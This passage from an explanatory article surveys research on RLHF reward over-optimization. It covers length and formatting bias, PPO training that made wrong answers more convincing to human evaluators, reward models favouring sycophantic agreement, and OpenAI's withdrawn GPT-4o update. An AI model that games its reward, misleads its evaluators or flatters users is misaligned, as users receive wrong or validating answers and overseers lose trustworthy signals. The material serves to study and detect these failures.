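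Labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and the experiment leaves out this additional source of error. Gao and colleagues call it a separate cause of over-optimization and name its absence as the main limitation of their work. In a real run, responses could therefore start getting worse sooner than the gold curves indicate.

People who cite the work can easily overlook these limits. For example, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes it as showing a decline in human preference evaluations, but no people judged the tuned models' responses. More recent work with gold models has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge of creative writing that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. They caution that this doesn't establish how well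 the judge agrees with people about stories a model writes after optimization.

### When does the turn come?

A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested PPO with an objective that rewards randomness in the model's responses and doesn't penalize distance from the starting model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion reached similar KL divergences without an immediate collapse. Reducing PPO's clip range from the usual 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimizing.

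The amount of preference data gives some guidance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much true reward a model can gain, which is roughly:

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence the model may use, and M is the number of comparisons. The fraction p is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt, so it reflects how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

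The limit comes from selecting the best of a finite number of responses. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so finding better responses takes exponentially more draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, which limits how good a response we can identify from the data. When K exceeds log(pM), the model is moving further than the data can guide it, and the extra distance risks over-optimization without increasing the possible gain.

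The useful KL budget therefore grows very slowly with data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds about 2.3 to it. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of responses instead of PPO. PPO needs more KL for the same gain, so their budgets can't serve as PPO settings.

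Methods without a separate reward model have a turning point too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, and the PPO formula fitted them well. Runs that could move far from the starting model often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Unlike in the PPO experiment, larger language models were less prone to over-optimization, perhaps because in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model.

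The choice of checkpoint can even change which training signal looks better. Raychev and colleagues tuned a story-writing model on the choices of a 4-billion-parameter judge model, using a version of DPO that keeps generating new responses to compare. The judge agreed with their gold judge on 60% of story pairs before it was trained and 83% afterward. With the trained judge, the story writer's Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained judge, the rating peaked lower but was at 542 at the same step, so a developer who looked only at the last checkpoint would have picked the less accurate judge.

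### Can developers see it in the training log?

The main curves in the training log are little help in finding the point where responses start to get worse. The proxy's score rises both before and after response quality peaks, and so does the KL divergence in a run without a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among DPO models of the same size, model quality had almost no relationship to training loss or to how accurately the model ranked pairs of responses.

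*EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping RLHF runs on a shared computing platform. Stopping runs when their training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the over-optimizing runs and cut short 24.7% of the healthy ones. The loss levels off at about the same stage in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. *EvalStop* proposes a rule based on separate evaluations of quality. Of the runs this rule stopped, 98.3% were over-optimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs.

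Stopping training at the right moment may work better than relying on a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an over-optimization detector to choose when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On both sets of prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained with an ordinary KL penalty. This fits the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a fixed coefficient sets the stopping point without any information about response quality.

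Comparing checkpoints with an independent judge is therefore a better way to find the peak than reading the log. The flat top of the gold curve suggests that the checkpoints don't have to be very close together. Because the judge's scores are noisy, the measured advantage of the best of many checkpoints will tend to be too high. A second comparison on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

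## How much of the gain comes from longer responses?

PPO-tuned models usually write longer responses than the models they started from. People often prefer longer responses, sometimes for their useful detail and sometimes only because they look thorough, so a reward model trained on people's choices may reward length itself. Wang and colleagues argue that length influences the reward this way because it is easier to capture in a single score than a quality like conciseness. PPO can then raise the reward just by making the model write more. We can estimate how much of a gain comes from length by comparing responses of similar length from before and after training.

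### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* with Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack consists of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with preferences based on users' upvotes. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote both responses in each pair and was instructed to make one worse, for example by being unhelpful.

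For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, tuned a starting model with PPO, and drew 500 responses each from the starting and tuned models on held-out prompts. They grouped the responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the average reward rose after tuning within each band. Then they averaged these changes, weighting each band by its total number of responses.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Total rise in reward | Rise at similar length | Share of total |
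|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. Length accounts for the smallest share of the gain on Stack, probably in part because the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit.

A small made-up case shows how the calculation works. Each model writes 100 responses, and there are only two bands.

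| | Short responses | Long responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80, averaging 0 | 20, averaging 1 | 0.2 |
| Tuned model | 20, averaging 0.1 | 80, averaging 1.1 | 0.9 |

The average reward rises by 0.7, but only a seventh of that gain comes from better responses of the same length, since short and long responses each improved by 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from 60 of the 100 responses moving from the short band to the long one, where rewards are 1 point higher.

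With any number of bands, the total change splits exactly into two sums:

change = Σ ½(p + q)(r′ − r) + Σ (q − p) · ½(r + r′)

For each band, p and q are the shares of the starting and tuned models' responses that fall in it, and r and r′ are the average rewards of those responses. The first sum is the gain at similar length (0.1 in the example), and the second is the effect of the shift between bands (0.6).

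This comparison requires both models to have responses in every length band, but on WebGPT their lengths barely overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated PPO with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT response to 120 tokens. After controlling for length, the share of the gain that remained was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The earlier 2% figure is therefore uncertain, but length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

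Each length band also mixes responses to different prompts. Reward models can score some prompts higher than others regardless of the response, so part of a difference within a band may come from the prompts. Comparing similar-length responses to the same prompt would avoid this but leave far fewer responses to compare.

### What happens when length is the only reward?

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

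r(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target length (156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack). The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the response has exactly L tokens. Another method tested involves no training. It draws eight responses from the starting model and keeps the longest.

Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models judged the results. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model, with the average response length in tokens in parentheses.

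| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no clear difference between the learned reward and the length formula. This is a poor result for the reward models, which were trained on thousands of preferences. The reward model for WebGPT amplified a slight preference for length in the data. The longer answer was preferred only 56% of the time, but the model's scores for different responses to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

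The result also casts doubt on the judges. If a model trained only to reach a certain length wins as often as one trained on preferences, a 58% win rate is weak evidence that the second model learned what people want. The researchers warn that the simulated annotators may favor length.

However, a simple preference for length can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text than length-only PPO but won less often, so length-only PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped, because it penalizes repetitive padding, which is unlikely under the starting model, more than added description. Without the penalty, the responses on those two datasets were longer but won less often.

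Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found that a length-only reward stops improving responses in longer runs. They rewarded the number of words, with no target length, for up to 5,000 PPO steps, whereas Singhal and colleagues had stopped by 400. Scores from a gold reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell while the length reward kept rising. By the end, responses had grown from 126 tokens to 351, and GPT-4 judged 76.5% of their sentences relevant to the question, down from 85.9%.

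This result is compatible with the earlier one, although Kim and Seo present it as a contradiction. The earlier runs were short and used a formula that reduced the reward for going past the target. A moderate push toward longer responses can help even if a stronger one ruins them.

### When longer responses are better

Some questions need a longer answer than the starting model gives. For open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, a later version of Kim and Seo's reward combined length with measures of relevance and non-repetition. For questions with a fixed answer, such as how many films a series has, it rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. The gold score then rose almost in step with the reward. The model trained with this combined reward also matched the starting model on a collection of standard language tasks, with both scoring 34.9, while the length-only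 model scored 7.4.

In two of the WebGPT samples that Singhal and colleagues published, the tuned model's response was much longer than the starting model's, but only the first was clearly better. The first question was which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper and plastic cups, while the tuned model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails but added a long explanation that the question hardly needed. The second question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory, while the tuned model wrote seven sentences, including a claim that muscle control keeps adults "upright while sleeping".

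Stiennon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that PPO's gains can remain after controlling for length. Adjusting for length lowered people's preference for the tuned models' summaries over human-written ones by only about 5 percentage points, and people still preferred the larger model's summaries 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The effect of length may have been limited because summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, which left little room for padding.

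Their reward model was still somewhat biased toward longer summaries. The researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then had other labelers compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made the summary longer, labelers preferred the edited version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, labelers preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. A model trained with PPO would therefore get too little reward for cutting unnecessary words.

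PPO can improve responses while shortening them. Singhal and colleagues removed examples from the Stack data until longer answers had no advantage over shorter ones, then trained a new reward model. The resulting PPO model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the simulated annotators preferred its responses to those of the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. The same filtering failed on WebGPT, where the new reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance.

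### How to control for length

The simplest way to control for length is matching, which means keeping only the prompts where the two responses have similar lengths, say within 10% of each other, and calculating the win rate on those. Matching needs no statistical model, but it may discard most of the data if PPO made nearly every response longer. The remaining prompts may also be unusual, such as questions with one-word answers. Grouping responses into length bands keeps more of the data and can show whether the tuned model is better at every length.

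Regression uses all the comparisons. In its basic form, it predicts the log odds that a judge will prefer the tuned model's response:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · d

To estimate the win rate at equal length, the evaluator fits P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bd))) to the judge's verdicts, then sets d to 0. P is the probability that the tuned response wins, and d measures how much longer it is than the untuned response, with 0 meaning equal length. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the tuned response wins 62% of the time when d is 1, but 55% when the two responses are equally long.

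The choice of d matters because 20 extra tokens double the length of a 20-token answer but barely change that of a 500-token answer. Stiennon and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two unnamed models. It divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, then standardizes the result.

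#### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied regression to a widely used benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Their regression has a term for the two models, a term for the difference in length, and a term for how difficult each instruction is. The length term levels off, so that a very large difference counts only a little more than a large one. They then set it to zero and average the predictions:

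length-controlled win rate = 100 · E[σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)]

The θ values are the general strengths of the evaluated model m and the baseline b. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values describe how difficulty affects each model. E is the average over instructions, and σ is the logistic function. A model compared with itself gets 50%, as with an ordinary win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and comparing the results with its normal responses. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on the instruction about length, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained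 with RLHF, which suggests that length had inflated their original scores.

The response lengths of the starting model and the tuned model need to overlap. If every tuned response is twice as long as the starting model's, the data contain no cases of equal length, so the regression can only extrapolate to them.

#### What the control can remove

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the PPO-trained model's response would be preferred if both responses were the same length, which isn't always what developers want to know. Suppose PPO teaches a model to add a necessary warning to its medical answers. The warning makes the answers both longer and better, so controlling for length may hide some of the improvement.

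In the news summary comparison mentioned earlier, labelers rated the first three sentences of an article higher than the human-written summary, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that about four-fifths of this lead would disappear at equal length. Some of the lead came from covering more of the article, and whether that should count depends on how short a summary the reader wants.

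LMSYS gives a similar warning about its own results, noting that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. A regression on existing votes can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

It is therefore best to report the ordinary and length-controlled win rates together. If they differ, the evaluator can help explain why by asking the starting model for more detail until its responses are about as long as the tuned model's, then repeating the comparison. If the tuned model's lead disappears, developers could have achieved the same gain by changing the prompt. If the lead remains, the judge prefers the tuned model's responses for something other than their length.

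### Length, formatting and tone in newer reward models and judges

Surface features other than length can also raise a reward model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as possible examples. Formatting seems to matter less than length to human voters. In the LMSYS regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

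LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the regression to emoji and to how positive a response sounds. LMArena points out that positive responses may also tend to be better, so controlling for positivity could again remove real differences in quality.

Reward models no longer always favor long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. An older model usually chose the wordy correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

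All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models favored the one that sounded certain. Controlling for length wouldn't remove this preference, and penalizing length could make its effects worse because hedging adds words.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty kept their original accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop. The penalized model's accuracy on multiple-choice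 questions didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

A correlation calculated across all prompts can also hide a length bias that remains among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models now favored shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. PPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so evaluators should measure the bias within prompts.

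A bias toward length matters only when the lengths differ. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model was biased toward the longer of two scenarios on an ethics test, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03 because the right and wrong options were about equally long. Responses from before and after PPO are rarely that close in length.

Judge models can have the same weakness. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judge models' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Evaluators can check a judge on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) built such a test for reward models from Chatbot Arena votes. The test includes only pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at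 least as much formatting. A judge that simply favors long, heavily formatted responses would get nearly all of these pairs wrong.

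## Do responses become more correct, or only more convincing?

Length and heavy use of bold text are easy to see, so evaluators can adjust for them. A wrong answer that looks right is harder to adjust for because it can fool the people judging the responses. Their approval can then rise after PPO even if the model is right no more often than before.

Suppose a judge either accepts each response as correct or rejects it. The share of responses accepted is:

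approval = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. In this made-up example, two tuned models have the same approval rate for different reasons.

| | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
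| Tuned model A | 65% | 70% | 40% | 59.5% |
| Tuned model B | 50% | 70% | 49% | 59.5% |

PPO training could raise approval by making a model right more often, or only by making people accept more of its mistakes. Nobody could tell which happened from approval alone, so an experiment on this question needs tasks with known answers.

### Approval and correctness before and after PPO

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used two tasks. In one, based on the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a story or article and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the other, based on the programming benchmark APPS, the model writes a program,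 which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The researchers fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then ran PPO with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward, for reading questions.** The reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about questions of the same kind.
- **General reward, for reading questions.** The reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
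- **Two-test reward, for programs.** A program earned 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so this reward was meant to imitate them. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, and the correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63.

For each dataset, evaluators judged both models' responses to 250 questions. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers who had access to the passage and 3 minutes per response. The 10 evaluators for the programming task were students who knew Python. They had 10 minutes and could run the program on their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had written a response, and evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

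| PPO run | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so approval rose mostly because evaluators accepted more wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers after training.

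The last column covers only the roughly 100 questions in each comparison that both models got wrong, so differences in the difficulty of the failed questions can't distort it. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the standard error of each increase is about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. The changes in approval are less certain. With 250 questions, their standard error is more than 4 points, so a rise of 6.0 could easily be chance.

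Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors on the tuned model's responses than on the starting model's. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into judging the tuned model's responses. For programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the tuned model's responses and 540 seconds on each of the starting model's.

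Before PPO, the model's mistakes were often easy to spot because its arguments contradicted themselves or its programs failed the first test. After PPO, its wrong answers used more consistent arguments and more plausible evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the few simple tests that evaluators tried.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for giving the right answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the model's arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Evaluators can therefore also overlook a real improvement in correctness.

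### Faults in the reading experiment

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work found serious problems in its code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted their critique in December 2025 and later presented it in the blog track of ICLR 2026. (Wen and colleagues' paper had appeared at the same machine-learning conference a year earlier.)

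They first reran the reading task with the general reward, and again the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. In the original run, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

This happened because the language model could hardly do better than guess, as the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. In about 86–88% of the examples, it did not. GPT-4o seems to have been a reasonable judge, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

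The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but no part of the story. It could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the story. PPO could therefore raise the reward mainly by making the arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2, the original language model, could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, as the reward rose, so did accuracy, from 49% to 72%.

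To see how much of this was due to the stories, the critics did another run with the new model and instructions but with both faults put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing stories account for most of the difference. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so changing the model or the instructions was enough to remove the decline seen in the original result. They didn't find out which change was responsible, because each full-story run used eight large graphics processors for about three days.

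The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't rerun this task, and they wrote in their original post that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

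### How much of the finding remains?

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the full text. Wen and colleagues added that popular training software often truncates its inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They also defended the word "unintended", because they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people.

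The critics answer that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also object that the paper doesn't mention these choices, which is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without a story. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received a shortened one, so most readers would take the omission for shorthand. The paper never mentions the cut at 482 tokens.

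The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the language model. Rewards are often based on the judgments of people who can't check everything, and it is useful to know what such rewards lead to. But hiding most of the story from the language model makes the task nearly impossible rather than imitating a weak judge, so we can conclude very little about PPO from the lack of improvement in correctness.

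The critique is limited because it reruns only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human study. It also looks for cases where reward rises while accuracy falls, but the original claim was that approval rises much more than correctness. A model whose accuracy stays flat could still have become more convincing. Even in the corrected run, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody measured how many of those wrong answers people would have accepted.

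That number matters less if accuracy improves enough. The share of all responses that are wrong and get accepted is (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate. With the false positive rates from the original general-reward run, we get:

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted mistakes, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, before PPO | 48% | 46.7% | 22% |
| Original run, after PPO | 50% | 70.2% | 35% |
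| Corrected run, before PPO | 51% | 46.7% (assumed) | 24% |
| Corrected run, after PPO | 28% | 70.2% (assumed) | 20% |

Even if PPO made the remaining mistakes as convincing as in the original experiment, people would accept slightly fewer mistakes overall. A developer would still want to know that the mistakes had become more convincing, because anyone who received one would be less likely to notice it.

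The critique probably affects the programming result least, but that result comes from only ten evaluators, and the test for a rise in their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049. The human judgments are good evidence that PPO can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't detect that they are wrong, but poor evidence of how often this happens when both models have the information they need.

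### What reading many responses together revealed

Chandna and colleagues found the truncation only because they noticed that their tuned models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Some runs always chose A and others always chose B, whatever the question.

None of the main measurements would have shown that the model always answered B. The reward rose as expected. Accuracy was about 50%, which could come from a model that tries and often fails or from one that gives the same letter every time. The human evaluators judged one response at a time, and "B" is a normal answer to a single question. The pattern appears only when someone compares many responses or counts the letters.

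Reading the starting model's responses was just as useful. This model, which the original researchers had fine-tuned and published, already chose B 88.5% of the time, and they hadn't known this. PPO strengthened the habit but didn't create it, so anyone who read only the PPO-trained model's responses would have blamed the wrong stage of training.

Developers can therefore add two easy checks to a before-and-after comparison. They can tabulate simple features of both models' responses, such as the answer chosen, the opening words and the share of refusals. They can also print a few prompts exactly as the language model and the reward model receive them, after any truncation, and try to answer the questions from that text to see whether the model had the information it needed.

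This kind of reading catches faults that leave a visible pattern. It is much less reliable for the subtle mistakes that Wen and colleagues studied, and they warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can also be misled.

### Why a reward can favor agreement

A response can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimizing a reward will increase sycophancy.

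Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it with probability p and otherwise corrects it. For the ideal tuned model, which reweights every response by exp(r/β), their result gives:

probability of agreeing after tuning = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here r is the reward, β is the KL penalty coefficient, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

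Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, β is 0.05, and every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one. Then m₁ is about 7.4 times m₀, and the ideal tuned model agrees 65% of the time. If the agreeing responses score 0.1 lower instead, it agrees only 3% of the time. When they score 0.1 higher, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time rises to about 7%, so the same score difference does less harm to a model that already gives the correct facts almost every time.

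Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction had the higher average on the rest.

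These averages predicted the effect of optimization. With best-of-n sampling, drawing more responses made the selected responses more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less so on the rest. On the full set of prompts, a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model, but this comparison involved only one pair of models, so it is a weak test of the theory.

The preference for agreement comes from the people who compare responses. They may choose the response that seems more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is most likely to hold the belief in question. They haven't tested this, but chatbot companies do get this kind of feedback from their users.

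### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The company's first statement called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

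OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, but it doesn't name the algorithm in its account, so this may not have been PPO. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

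It is easy to see how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The main one scores an honest correction 0.5 higher than a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. With a weight of 30% on thumbs, the correction leads by 0.11. With a weight of 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training starts to push the model the other way. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

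Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. However, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Lower scores in math, coding or general chat | Sycophancy, because none of the release tests measured it |
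| A/B test | Responses that users dislike | Responses that users like but that are bad for them |
| Safety evaluations | Help with harm that a malicious user intends | Flattery of an ordinary user |
| Expert testers | Changes in manner that nobody had thought to measure | How common or how harmful a change is |

The A/B test was probably the most misleading. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, and the update was trained partly on the same kind of rating, so a good result was likely whether or not the responses had improved. This is the same mistake as judging a tuned model with its own reward model, except that here real people gave the ratings.

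OpenAI trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (as reprinted by Khaleej Times), employees recall that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Employees also said that users of the new version were more likely to return daily, so the usage figures were misleading too.

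According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had the problem. A before-and-after comparison measures only the change between two models, so if the earlier model was already too agreeable, a tuned model that is equally agreeable will seem fine.

OpenAI said it would make several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks it runs before a release.
- Problems with behavior, including hallucination, deception and personality, could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
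- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.

All of this comes from the company, which has published no data that would let outsiders separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The new rule on qualitative evidence also has a drawback, since testers will sometimes object to a harmless change in style.

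A direct test can settle many such disagreements. The evaluator asks each model a set of factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong suggestion from the user, and checks the answers. Suppose the starting model gets 80% right when asked neutrally and 74% with the wrong suggestion, while the tuned model gets 82% and 62%. The tuned model is slightly more accurate on neutral questions, so a test with only those questions would record an improvement and miss that the model now follows wrong suggestions much more often.

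## Does a better reward model make higher reward a safer guide?

PPO can increase reward through flattery, padding or a confident tone only if the reward model scores them too highly, so an obvious remedy is a better reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs of responses in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. A reward model that ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 75%, while guessing would give about 50%.

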